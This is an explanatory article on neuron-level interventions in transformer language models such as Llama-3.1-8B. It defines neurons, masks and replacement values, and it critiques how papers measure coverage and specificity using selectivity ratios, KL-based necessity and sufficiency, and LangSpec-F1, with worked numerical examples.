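# Specificity and coverage in neuron-level interventions on language models

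## Neurons, masks and interventions

In a neuron-level intervention, researchers choose some of a language model's neurons, set their activations (the values they compute for a given input) to zero or to other values, and compare the model's output with and without the change. Choosing too few neurons may miss part of what produces the behaviour, while choosing too many may damage abilities the researchers didn't intend to change.

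### The layer and its neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The dominant design, the transformer, is a stack of layers with the same structure. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer updates it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many neuron studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

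Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector at a verb can take in information about its subject. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write both blocks as additions to a running total. If r is the vector at one position when it enters the layer, then

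r′ = r + Attention(r, and the vectors at earlier positions)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Neither block overwrites it, so the vector at the top of the stack is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added. Removing one addition leaves the earlier ones in place, but every later block then computes on a slightly different input.

The formulas omit a small step. As *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out for the Llama family, the model rescales a vector to a standard length before using it. Let x be the rescaled vector that enters the MLP. The MLP in the original transformer multiplied x by one matrix, applied a nonlinear function and multiplied the result by a second matrix. Llama and many other recent models use a gated version with three matrices:

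h = act(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

MLP output = W_down h

In Llama-3.1-8B, W_gate and W_up each have 14,336 rows and turn the 4,096 entries of x into 14,336 numbers. The function act, which in Llama is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), applies to each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. W_down then turns the 14,336 numbers back into 4,096, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

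A neuron is one entry of h, written h_i. Its value is the product of two factors, the SiLU of the output from row i of W_gate and the output from row i of W_up. If the gate row gives 3 and the up row gives −0.5, h_i is SiLU(3) × (−0.5), or about 2.86 × (−0.5) = −1.43. If the gate row gives −5 instead, SiLU returns about −0.03, and h_i stays near zero for any moderate output from the up row. Each neuron has a separate value at every token position.

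What a neuron contributes becomes clear from a rewriting of the output in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025):

W_down h = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … + h_14336 v_14336

Here v_i is column i of W_down, a fixed vector with 4,096 entries. Neuron i can therefore add only a multiple of v_i to the residual stream, and h_i sets the size and sign of that multiple. Intervening on the neuron changes only that multiple.

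The neuron is taken at this point in the computation because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, which gives each entry a role of its own. Nothing comparable singles out the individual entries of the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement by looking for the smallest set of units that reproduces the model's choice of verb form when all other units of the same kind are held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were entries of h than when they were entries of the MLP output, W_down h.

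Papers define "neuron" differently, so their counts differ. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) use the definition above in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) place the neuron at the gate projection, before the multiplication, and also count units in the attention block. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a row of any weight matrix in the attention or MLP block, or more plainly, a weight row. By the published dimensions, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 weight rows, three times its number of neurons under the definition above, so "1% of neurons" in a study of weight rows refers to a different, larger set of units.

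### The mask and the replacement value

A mask records which neurons an intervention changes. It is a vector m with one entry per neuron: 1 for a neuron that changes and 0 for a neuron that stays as it is. The mask size is the number of ones. Given a replacement value b_i for each chosen neuron, the intervention is

ĥ_i = (1 − m_i) h_i + m_i b_i

The formula returns h_i where m_i is 0 and b_i where m_i is 1. The model then multiplies W_down by ĥ instead of h and continues as usual. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) used this formula on an LSTM (an older kind of network) with 1,300 hidden units, and trained the mask and the replacement values together. Some papers reverse the convention. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026), for example, a zero in the mask marks a component that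 the intervention removes.

The replacement value determines the kind of change:

- To silence a neuron, researchers set b_i to zero or to the neuron's average over a body of text. Both go by the name of ablation.
- To scale it, they set b_i to c × h_i, where a factor c between 0 and 1 weakens the neuron and a factor above 1 strengthens it.
- To set it, they give b_i a value of their choosing. This may be a constant, or the value that the same neuron took on another input, a technique known as patching.

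The result of an intervention and the damage it does depend on the values given to the neurons, as well as on which neurons are chosen. In De Cao and colleagues' LSTM, for example, the learned value for one unit was about −1.00 when the aim was a singular verb and about 0.52 when the aim was a plural one.

Researchers must also choose the token positions at which to intervene. Shilov and colleagues intervene only at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. De Cao and colleagues tried both a single position and all positions up to the prediction.

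### Changing a run and changing the weights

An intervention on activations takes place while the model runs. A short piece of code, usually called a hook, replaces h with ĥ at the chosen layer. The weights don't change, so removing the hook restores the model's original behavior. The hook can also make the replacement for only some prompts.

The alternative is to edit the weights and save the result. Neuron i in a gated MLP depends on three sets of weights: row i of W_gate, row i of W_up and column i of W_down. Zeroing row i of W_up makes the second factor of h_i zero, so h_i is zero too. Zeroing row i of W_gate has the same effect, because SiLU(0) is 0. Zeroing column i of W_down leaves h_i unchanged but stops it from adding anything to the residual stream. Any one of these edits silences the neuron at every position of every prompt, provided the MLP has no bias terms. Elhelo and colleagues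 therefore treat zeroing a neuron's activation as equivalent to zeroing its parameters. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) deletes both rows and the column to make the model smaller and faster.

A permanent edit can scale a neuron's contribution as well as silence it. Multiplying column i of W_down by c multiplies the contribution by c. To hold the neuron at a nonzero value b_i, the editor must zero the column and then add the constant vector b_i v_i to the MLP's output. The standard Llama MLP has no bias term to store this vector.

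Eswar and colleagues change only the weights, zeroing whole rows without further training. The result is an ordinary model file that runs without special code. Zeroing a row of W_gate or W_up silences one neuron, but zeroing a row of W_down removes one of the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output, and with it a small part of what every neuron in the layer contributes. Results about weight rows therefore may not hold for neurons.

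### The number of neurons

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons as the number of layers times the width of h. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 32 × 14,336 = 458,752. Applying the same formula to the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the totals for the two larger models in the family.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | All neurons | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
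|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 46 | 459 | 4,588 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 229 | 2,294 | 22,938 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 671 | 6,709 | 67,092 |

Percentages can make a mask look smaller than it is. One per cent of the neurons in the 8B model is 4,588, which is about 143 per layer if they are spread evenly, or nearly a third of a layer if they are all in one. A mask size is easiest to interpret when the author gives the count, the share and the distribution across layers.

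### What researchers use interventions for

High activity on a certain kind of text is weak evidence of what a neuron does, because a neuron can respond to a subject without affecting the model's predictions. Many interventions therefore test the effect directly, for example by silencing the neuron. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They silenced the six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and compared the model's predictions before and after by KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The median divergence was 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". When they silenced six randomly chosen neurons instead, the divergence stayed close to zero on most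 prompts, so the effect depends on which neurons are silenced.

Yamamoto and colleagues applied the same logic to a much broader ability. They suppressed under 1% of the units they counted, choosing those that contributed to answering questions about different cultures. Scores on cultural benchmarks fell by up to 30%, while scores on general language tests changed little.

A second use is steering, which means pushing the model towards a different output. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing a given city, which requires the model to work out the state first. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, including the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describes a milder form, in which researchers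 reweighted selected neurons so that the model would follow the text in its prompt when it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Steering can also be permanent, as when Eswar and colleagues zeroed weight rows in four instruction-tuned models to make them refuse requests involving hate and crime.

Some interventions are meant to remove knowledge, such as an outdated fact or information that a developer does not want the model to reveal. Elhelo and colleagues trained masks over neurons and attention heads, each aimed at one fact in one question format. They tested facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Zeroing the selected components lowered accuracy on the targeted combination of fact and format by 29% to 89% of its original level. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in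 the same format. This is a good result for a narrow edit, but it does not remove the fact, since the model could still give the answer when the question came in another format.

### Neurons and concepts

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to, or contribute to, several unrelated concepts. This makes selecting neurons harder, because silencing a polysemantic neuron can affect all of its concepts. Researchers disagree about how much of this apparent mixing is real and where it comes from.

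Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature would then be spread across many neurons, each of which would take part in representing many features. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

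Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common response to the problem. An SAE is a separately trained network that converts a vector of activations into a much longer vector whose entries are nearly all zero, then reconstructs the original from it. Training penalises both reconstruction error and large entries, in the hope that each nonzero entry, known as a feature, will stand for one concept. Zhang and colleagues report that the longer vector usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the residual stream, and note that reconstruction errors can affect the rest of the model.

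An SAE gives researchers different units, but they still have to choose which ones to intervene on. Testing every combination of neurons is impractical because Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion possible pairs alone. Researchers therefore score and rank the neurons, then choose a cutoff to decide which ones, and how many, to include in the mask.

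## What specificity and coverage mean and how they are measured

Coverage is how much of the target an intervention reaches, and specificity is how little it changes everything else. Papers use these terms, and near-synonyms such as recall and selectivity, for several different quantities, and an intervention can score well on one and badly on another.

### Coverage of neurons, inputs and predictions

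Neuron coverage is the share of the responsible neurons that the mask contains. If R is the set of neurons that produce the target and M is the set in the mask, then

neuron coverage = |M ∩ R| / |R|

where |M ∩ R| is the number of neurons in both sets. In practice nobody has an independent list of R, so researchers compare one method's choices with another's. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had identified neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, 28 for plain sums and 15 for questions about weekdays. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons with their own scoring rule, the top 40 for each task contained 17 of the 28 (61%) and 14 of the 15 (93%). A neuron that both methods missed would not lower either figure.

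Input coverage is the share of relevant inputs on which the intervention works. If X is a set of test inputs in which the target appears, then

input coverage = (inputs in X on which the target changes as intended) / (all inputs in X)

The result depends on X, which should include the phrasings and tasks in which the target normally appears, and on how researchers collect X. Shilov and colleagues sampled their 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without first checking whether their six neurons affected them, so the sample could include prompts that the neurons miss. They also started from the neurons and looked at 20,339 prompts on which the group containing the six passed their causal tests. Of these, 99.7% ended in "an", which shows that the group rarely passes on other prompts but not how many "an" prompts it fails to affect.

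Prediction coverage is the share of a model's predictions that small groups of neurons can explain. Shilov and colleagues put it at 10.3%, against 3% for a random baseline, when they required a group to account for at least one layer's contribution. Because the measure applies to the whole model rather than a particular target, a low figure does not rule out a good mask for one behaviour.

### Few side effects, or more effect than random neurons

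Papers often support a claim of specificity by showing that the chosen neurons matter more than the same number of random ones. This shows that the chosen neurons are important, but not what they are important for. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), masking a small set of "keystone" units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caused a complete collapse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A random mask had to include nearly 10% of all units before accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero. Masking the keystone units still has almost no specificity, because it damages every ability tested.

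*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) gives a less extreme example. Deactivating 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, lowered performance by 17.8%, while deactivating 28 random neurons had a negligible effect. The drop therefore depended on which neurons were deactivated. Researchers would also need scores on unrelated tasks to tell whether the damage was confined to the target.

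A random comparison is still worth making if it is fair. Disturbing some layers does more damage than disturbing others, so a random mask should have the same distribution across layers as the real one. For each layer in which the real mask has k neurons, a layer-matched random control picks k of the layer's other neurons at random. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this design for attention heads, so that the choice of layers cannot explain a difference in results.

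*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) shows how an unmatched control can mislead, although it removes whole layers rather than neurons. The researchers removed six attention layers from a model that combines attention layers with layers that need less computation. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 625 afterwards. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154, so the targeted removal looks 66 times less damaging. But one random set included layer 0 and produced a perplexity of 204,370. The random sets without layer 0 averaged only 350, so the targeted removal did more damage than they did.

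### The on-target and off-target drops

To measure side effects directly, researchers test the model before and after the intervention, both on tasks that involve the target and on tasks that do not:

on-target drop = average fall in score on target tasks

off-target drop = average fall in score on other tasks

ratio = on-target drop / off-target drop

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this ratio for neurons associated with seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, with each neuron's value taken at the gate, before the multiplication. The researchers replaced the chosen neurons' values with their averages over the other languages. They then measured the rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher when the model gives the actual words of a text a lower probability. Their selectivity score is

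selectivity = Σ (average NLL rise inside A) / Σ (average NLL rise outside A)

where A is the language or group of languages that a mask targets, and both sums run over all the masks. Adding before dividing prevents one language with a tiny off-target rise from dominating the score. It does not help when the off-target rises are tiny for every language.

The researchers compared their selector with LAPE, an earlier selector by Tang and colleagues (2024) that picks neurons active mainly on one language. They tested the neurons on Wikipedia articles and on FLORES, a set of translated sentences.

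| Neurons chosen by | Test text | Number of neurons | On-target NLL rise | Off-target NLL rise | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selectors | Wikipedia | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
| Both selectors | FLORES | 989 | 0.395 | 0.001 | 461 |
| New selector only | Wikipedia | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| LAPE only | Wikipedia | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |

The top two rows describe the same neurons, yet their selectivity is more than twice as high on FLORES as on Wikipedia. On-target damage is about 50% larger on FLORES. The rest of the increase comes from off-target damage, which is about 0.0013 on Wikipedia and 0.0009 on FLORES, though both round to 0.001. On Wikipedia, the neurons that only the new selector chose did more damage to their target languages than the neurons that both selectors chose, and only 0.003 to other languages, but their selectivity is little more than a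 third as high. The selectivity score of 5 for the LAPE-only neurons is more informative, because their off-target damage is large enough to measure and equals a fifth of their on-target damage.

A random control helps show how small these differences are. The researchers drew random neurons, matched layer by layer, and moved each one from its usual value by as many standard deviations as the neuron it replaced. NLL rose by 0.013 on both the target language and the others. With the new selector's full set of single-language neurons, it rose by 1.198 on the target language and 0.006 on the others. This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but an off-target difference of 0.003 is well below the 0.013 rise that random neurons caused.

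The ratio doesn't work when its denominator is negative. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the new selector's masks lowered accuracy on the target language by 4.94 percentage points and raised it on the other languages by 0.02 points, which gives a ratio of −247. LAPE's masks lowered accuracy by 2.75 and 0.07 points, for a ratio of 39. LAPE therefore scores higher, although its masks reduced accuracy less on the target language and changed it slightly more on the other languages. Belebele has 900 questions per language, so 0.02 points is less than a fifth of one question.

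Accuracy ratios can mislead in the same way when they are positive. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the ratio is 44 for language neurons and 11 for formal reasoning neurons, even though the reasoning neurons had the larger on-target effect. The language ratio is higher because the off-target drop for language neurons was under half a point.

It is safer to report both drops, with an estimate of how much each would vary if the test were repeated. To estimate the noise in measurements of how neurons respond to a concept, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, generates two sets of prompts from the same written specification and uses the difference between their results as the unit of noise. Researchers could do the same with off-target tests. If the off-target drop is no larger than the noise, they can say that they detected no side effect, but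 the ratio is not useful.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The measures above rely on test scores. Shilov and colleagues instead compare the model's full predictions, using KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t. Let p be the normal prediction for a prompt, S a set of layers and C the group of neurons under test in those layers. They compute three quantities:

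necessity = KL(p ‖ prediction with C silenced)

sufficiency = KL(p ‖ prediction with every MLP neuron in S silenced except C)

layer necessity = KL(p ‖ prediction with every MLP neuron in S silenced)

A few "always on" neurons, meaning those among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts, stay active in the sufficiency and layer-necessity tests. A high necessity value means that removing the group changes the prediction. For sufficiency, a low value is better because it means the group alone preserves the prediction. The layer-necessity test is included because some layers contribute little to a given prediction, and any group in those layers would look sufficient. A group passes on a prompt if necessity and layer necessity are at least 0.7 and sufficiency is at most 0.2.

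The median necessity of the six "an" neurons, measured by silencing them, was 4.99. Keeping only those six plus four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. Silencing everything except the always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than silencing the six alone. The values therefore do not add up across neurons and cannot be read as shares of a prediction.

To remove an ability, a researcher needs to silence a necessary group of neurons. Silencing a group that is only sufficient may leave the ability intact, because other neurons may also be able to support it. A group can be necessary even if no single neuron in it is. Silencing any one of the six neurons changed little while the other five remained active.

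Neither measure distinguishes effects on the target from side effects, because KL divergence rises with any change in the prediction. A mask that ruined the model would have high necessity on every prompt. To test specificity, researchers have to repeat the necessity measurement on prompts without the target, where necessity should be close to zero.

### LangSpec-F1

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, combine damage to the target and stability elsewhere in a single score. They looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B-Base, an older Meta model, counting each column of the MLP's weight matrices as a neuron. Their method starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. This gives every neuron a relevance score for every text. They then calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's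 scores in each language:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

R is the relevance score, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most scores lie near the mean and a few are extreme. Le and Li expect this pattern when a language depends on a neuron, so they select neurons with high kurtosis in the target language relative to the others. They treat these neurons only as candidates and test them by setting their outputs to zero.

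The score for a mask uses the fall in the target language's test result, Δ_target, the largest fall in any other language, Δ_other, and the target language's original result, S. Improvements count as zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are

precision = Δ_target / (Δ_target + Δ_other)

recall = Δ_target / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

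Precision carries the same information as an on-target/off-target ratio but stays between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when the target and the worst-affected other language fall by the same amount. The formula uses the largest fall among the other languages, not the average, so a large fall in one of them lowers precision even if the rest barely change. Recall is low when a mask barely lowers the target score. For example, LAPE's Chinese mask lowered the Chinese score by 0.6 points and no other score, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.017 and its LangSpec-F1 is 0.034.

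CRANE's Vietnamese mask lowered accuracy on the Vietnamese part of Belebele from 37.2% to 22.3%, a fall of 14.9 points. The largest fall in another language was 10.6 points, in English. Precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. The table gives the falls in percentage points for all three masks. English is measured on MMLU and Chinese on C-Eval, both multiple-choice exams. The last column is for a random mask of the same size.

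| Language of the mask | Fall in English | Fall in Chinese | Fall in Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 | LangSpec-F1, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 | 0.153 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 | 0.060 |

Only the Vietnamese mask clearly harmed its own language more than the others, and it also did considerable damage to English. The Chinese mask harmed Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese and scored about half as well as random neurons. This result contradicts Le and Li's claim that CRANE beats the random baseline in every setting.

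The score overstates the English result, because guessing earns about 25% on these tests. Before the intervention, the model scored 20.8 points above chance in English and 12.2 in Vietnamese. The English mask removed about half of that margin in English and three quarters of it in Vietnamese. LangSpec-F1 doesn't reflect this because it compares raw drops in accuracy on different tests. Recall has the same problem, since the Vietnamese mask pushed accuracy below chance, leaving no measurable ability on the test, yet its recall is only 0.40.

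LangSpec-F1 can also be high when a mask damages the model generally. Suppose two languages start with equal scores and a mask reduces both to zero. Precision is then 0.5, recall is 1 and LangSpec-F1 is 0.67, higher than any score CRANE achieved. A high LangSpec-F1 is evidence of specificity only if precision is also well above 0.5.

Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade the model's open-ended answers from 1 to 10. On these grades, the English mask scored 0.53, the Chinese mask 0.46 and the Vietnamese mask 0.13, nearly the reverse of the exam results for Chinese and Vietnamese. The Vietnamese mask lowered the English grade by 1.10 and the Vietnamese grade by only 0.21, but the Vietnamese grade started at 1.93 and had little room to fall. In the chat version of the model, the Vietnamese grade started at 7.01, and the same mask lowered it by 2.07, compared with 0.07 for English and 1.31 for Chinese.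 The evidence for a Vietnamese-specific set is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence for the English and Chinese sets depends heavily on the test.

### Cases where the definitions are hard to apply

A mask may change only the usual wording of an answer. Elhelo and colleagues' masks had little effect on a fact outside the targeted question format. That small drop is a minor side effect if the target is the fact in that format, but it means poor input coverage if the target is the fact itself. Researchers therefore need to state the target before they run the test, or they can present either a small or a large drop as a success.

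Test prompts must vary in everything except the target to reveal masks that depend on particular wording. Prompts written from a template keep the same names, length and surrounding text, so they can't show whether a mask depends on any of these. Wilam addresses this problem for concepts in Python code. For the "for" loop, he generates prompts that contain real loops and varies everything around them at the rates found in a large collection of code. He then generates a second set in which the word "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment. If these prompts were used to test an intervention, the first set would measure coverage, and the second would show whether the mask had affected the token instead of the concept.

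A mask may also look specific because researchers tested only distant tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, silencing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by about 20 points, but on reasoning tasks by less than half a point. A researcher who targeted subject–verb agreement and checked only arithmetic would conclude that the mask had almost no side effects. Researchers should first check for side effects on the tasks or facts most similar to the target, as Elhelo and colleagues did when they tested other facts in the same format.

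It is not always obvious in advance which other languages an intervention will affect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that almost all neurons associated with Chinese are also associated with at least one other language. Masking the neurons associated only with Chinese raised NLL on Chinese Wikipedia by just 0.01, while masking a set that Chinese shares with Japanese raised it by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A test that used only English for comparison would miss the effect on Japanese and make the shared set look highly specific to Chinese.

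Whether the damage to Japanese counts as a side effect depends on how researchers define the target. If the target is Chinese alone, the rise of 0.92 for Japanese goes in the denominator of the selectivity score. The researchers define the target as Chinese and Japanese together, so the rise goes in the numerator. This choice changes the score greatly, even though the model and the mask stay the same.

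"French" raises the same difficulty. A mask for French could affect French vocabulary, spelling, agreement between nouns and adjectives, or the model's tendency to reply in French. Spanish has similar agreement rules, so a mask that disrupts agreement in both languages may have affected a real part of French while also damaging Spanish. Different tests also measure different parts of a language. NLL on French text reflects all of them at once, whereas an exam in French also measures knowledge of the subject being tested.

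Steering experiments show that the choice of test can change which neurons appear to matter. In these experiments, setting the neurons of the old and new languages to suitable averages was meant to switch the language of the model's output. With 68 English neurons whose average activation on English is positive, switching into English worked in 96% of cases, but switching from English to another language worked in only 15%. With 68 English neurons whose average is negative, switching into English worked in only 43% of cases, but switching out of it worked in 76%. A mask for "English" could therefore have high or low coverage depending on whether the target is switching into English or out of it.

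## Why larger masks tend to be less specific

A researcher who wants more coverage can extend the mask to neurons further down the ranked list. These extra neurons usually increase the off-target drop proportionally more than the on-target drop, so the mask becomes less specific as it grows.

### The argument and a worked example

The argument has four premises:

1. Selectors rank neurons imperfectly. Some neurons that do not contribute to the target rank above some that do.
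2. The ranking is still much better than chance, so the best candidates come first and useful neurons become rarer further down the list.
3. Nearly every neuron has some use outside the target, so changing it does a little damage elsewhere.
4. Effects roughly add up. The drop from a whole mask is close to the sum of the drops from changing each neuron alone.

If all four hold, each added neuron buys less of the target on average, while its cost stays about the same.

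Suppose 20 neurons carry the target, and silencing each one lowers the target score by 4 points. Silencing any neuron, including these 20, also lowers the score on other tasks by 0.1 points. The selector ranks 15 of these neurons in its top 20 and the other five among the next 80.

| Neurons in the mask | Target neurons among them | On-target drop | Off-target drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
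| Top 20 | 15 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Next 80 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Top 100 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 8 |

Growing the mask from 20 neurons to 100 raises the on-target drop by a third and multiplies the off-target drop by five. In general, if a mask of k neurons contains T of the target neurons, then

ratio = 4T / 0.1k = 40 × T/k

The ratio therefore depends only on T/k, the share of the mask's neurons that belong to the target. A perfect selector would raise the 20-neuron mask's ratio from 30 to 40, but it could not improve the 100-neuron mask, which already contains all 20 target neurons.

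The larger mask can still be the right choice despite its lower ratio. Its last 80 neurons lower the target score by 20 points and scores on other tasks by 8, which is worthwhile if a point on the target matters more than 0.4 points on other tasks. Someone removing dangerous knowledge from a model might accept that loss, but someone trying to learn which neurons produce a behaviour probably would not, since 80 of the 100 neurons have nothing to do with it.

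### How quickly the gains run out

For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that a good ranking reaches almost all of the useful neurons early. They scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers. One is the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural. The other is the gradient, which is how strongly the model's preference for the correct verb form responds to a small change in that activation. They kept the highest-scoring neurons active, held the others at their average values and calculated

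faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons active, and ∅ is the model with no neurons active. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula, but with the chosen neurons' activations replaced by their averages and the other neurons left active. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

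With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly perfect on average across four kinds of sentence. That is about 0.04% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and possibly less, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. Averaging out these 200 removes nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, so a mask ten times larger could hardly remove more. The experiment tests only the choice between two verb forms, so it does not measure how much the larger mask would disrupt other behavior.

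When Arora and colleagues scored neurons with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several intermediate activation values, they needed somewhat larger sets of neurons than of SAE features. After they switched to RelP, which calculates the gradient once after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, the neuron and feature sets were about the same size and quality. The model and its neurons were the same in both tests, so some neurons in the larger sets were there only because of ranking errors.

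Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, compared small and large sets of units on 12 tasks. The units were entries of the attention heads' outputs, so the results may not carry over to MLP neurons. The goal was to make a model do a task, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital, without worked examples in the prompt. They measured the difference in each unit's average activation between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, then added a multiple of that difference to each chosen unit at the last token position.

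The simpler version of the method ranks the units once and multiplies all their differences by the same factor. The full version repeatedly revises both the choice of units and the factor for each one. The table gives accuracy for sets of 64 units and for sets as large as the residual stream, which has between 2,560 and 4,096 entries in these models. The answer appears in the prompt in "extractive" tasks but not in "abstractive" ones.

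| Model and tasks | 64 units, ranked once | Thousands, ranked once | 64 units, revised | Thousands, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 66% | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | 53% | 80% | 87% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 72% | 88% | 86% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 73% | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen 3 8B, extractive | 65% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 74% | 85% | 96% | 99% |

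With the full method, 40 to 64 times as many units raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Accuracy on the extractive tasks had little room to improve, but on the abstractive tasks it levelled off at about 90%. The 64 units are fewer than 0.1% of the attention units in each model, and on many tasks between 4 and 32 were enough.

When Ernst and colleagues ranked the units only once, the larger sets gained between 11 and 27 points. Much of the apparent need for a large set therefore came from the simpler method. The full method improves both the choice of units and the strengths, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

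### Whether effects add up

The same experiments cast doubt on the premise that effects add up. To rank thousands of units without testing each one, Ernst and colleagues estimate the effect of adding δ to a unit as

effect ≈ gradient × δ

If the linear estimate were exact, doubling δ would double the effect, and changing two units together would have the sum of their separate effects. The estimate was tested on the French translation task in Llama 3.2 3B, using units sampled from the 16 with the largest predicted effects. Some of these units lowered the logit of the correct word when they were predicted to raise it, and the logit did not change in proportion to δ. Pairs of units in different layers also interacted, and the best result came from changing the two units with different strengths.

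The sums in the worked example are therefore only a rough guide. The five target neurons that the selector ranks low might add much more or much less than 20 points once the other 15 are silenced. The finding that gains flatten does not depend on additivity, however, because Ernst and colleagues measured it on whole sets. They recorded only success on the intended task in each of their 12 tasks, so their results do not show whether side effects add up.

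### A test that measures only the target

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, including versions fine-tuned for medicine. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of medical articles and counted a neuron as active when its gate value was above zero. They then zeroed the activations of increasingly large groups of the neurons they had identified and gave the models a range of medical tests.

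| Share of the identified neurons silenced | Average fall in medical performance |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 20% |
| Top 5% | 62.6% |
| 100% | 93% |

The percentages in the left column refer to the identified neurons, so the first mask contains less than 1% of the model. The drops appear to be relative to the original scores. Masking the first 1% of the identified neurons lowers performance by 20 points. The next 4% lower it by about 11 points per additional 1%, and the last 95% by about 0.3 points per additional 1%. This fits the premise that the best candidates come first, but the smaller effect at the end would appear with almost any ranking, because performance cannot fall below zero.

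Tanwar and colleagues list only medical benchmarks, so their table shows a drop in medical performance but not whether the drop is specific to medicine. Their method of identifying neurons also makes general damage likely, because a neuron that helps with English grammar is active on medical articles as well as legal or historical ones. To isolate medical neurons, they would have needed to compare activity on medical and other text.

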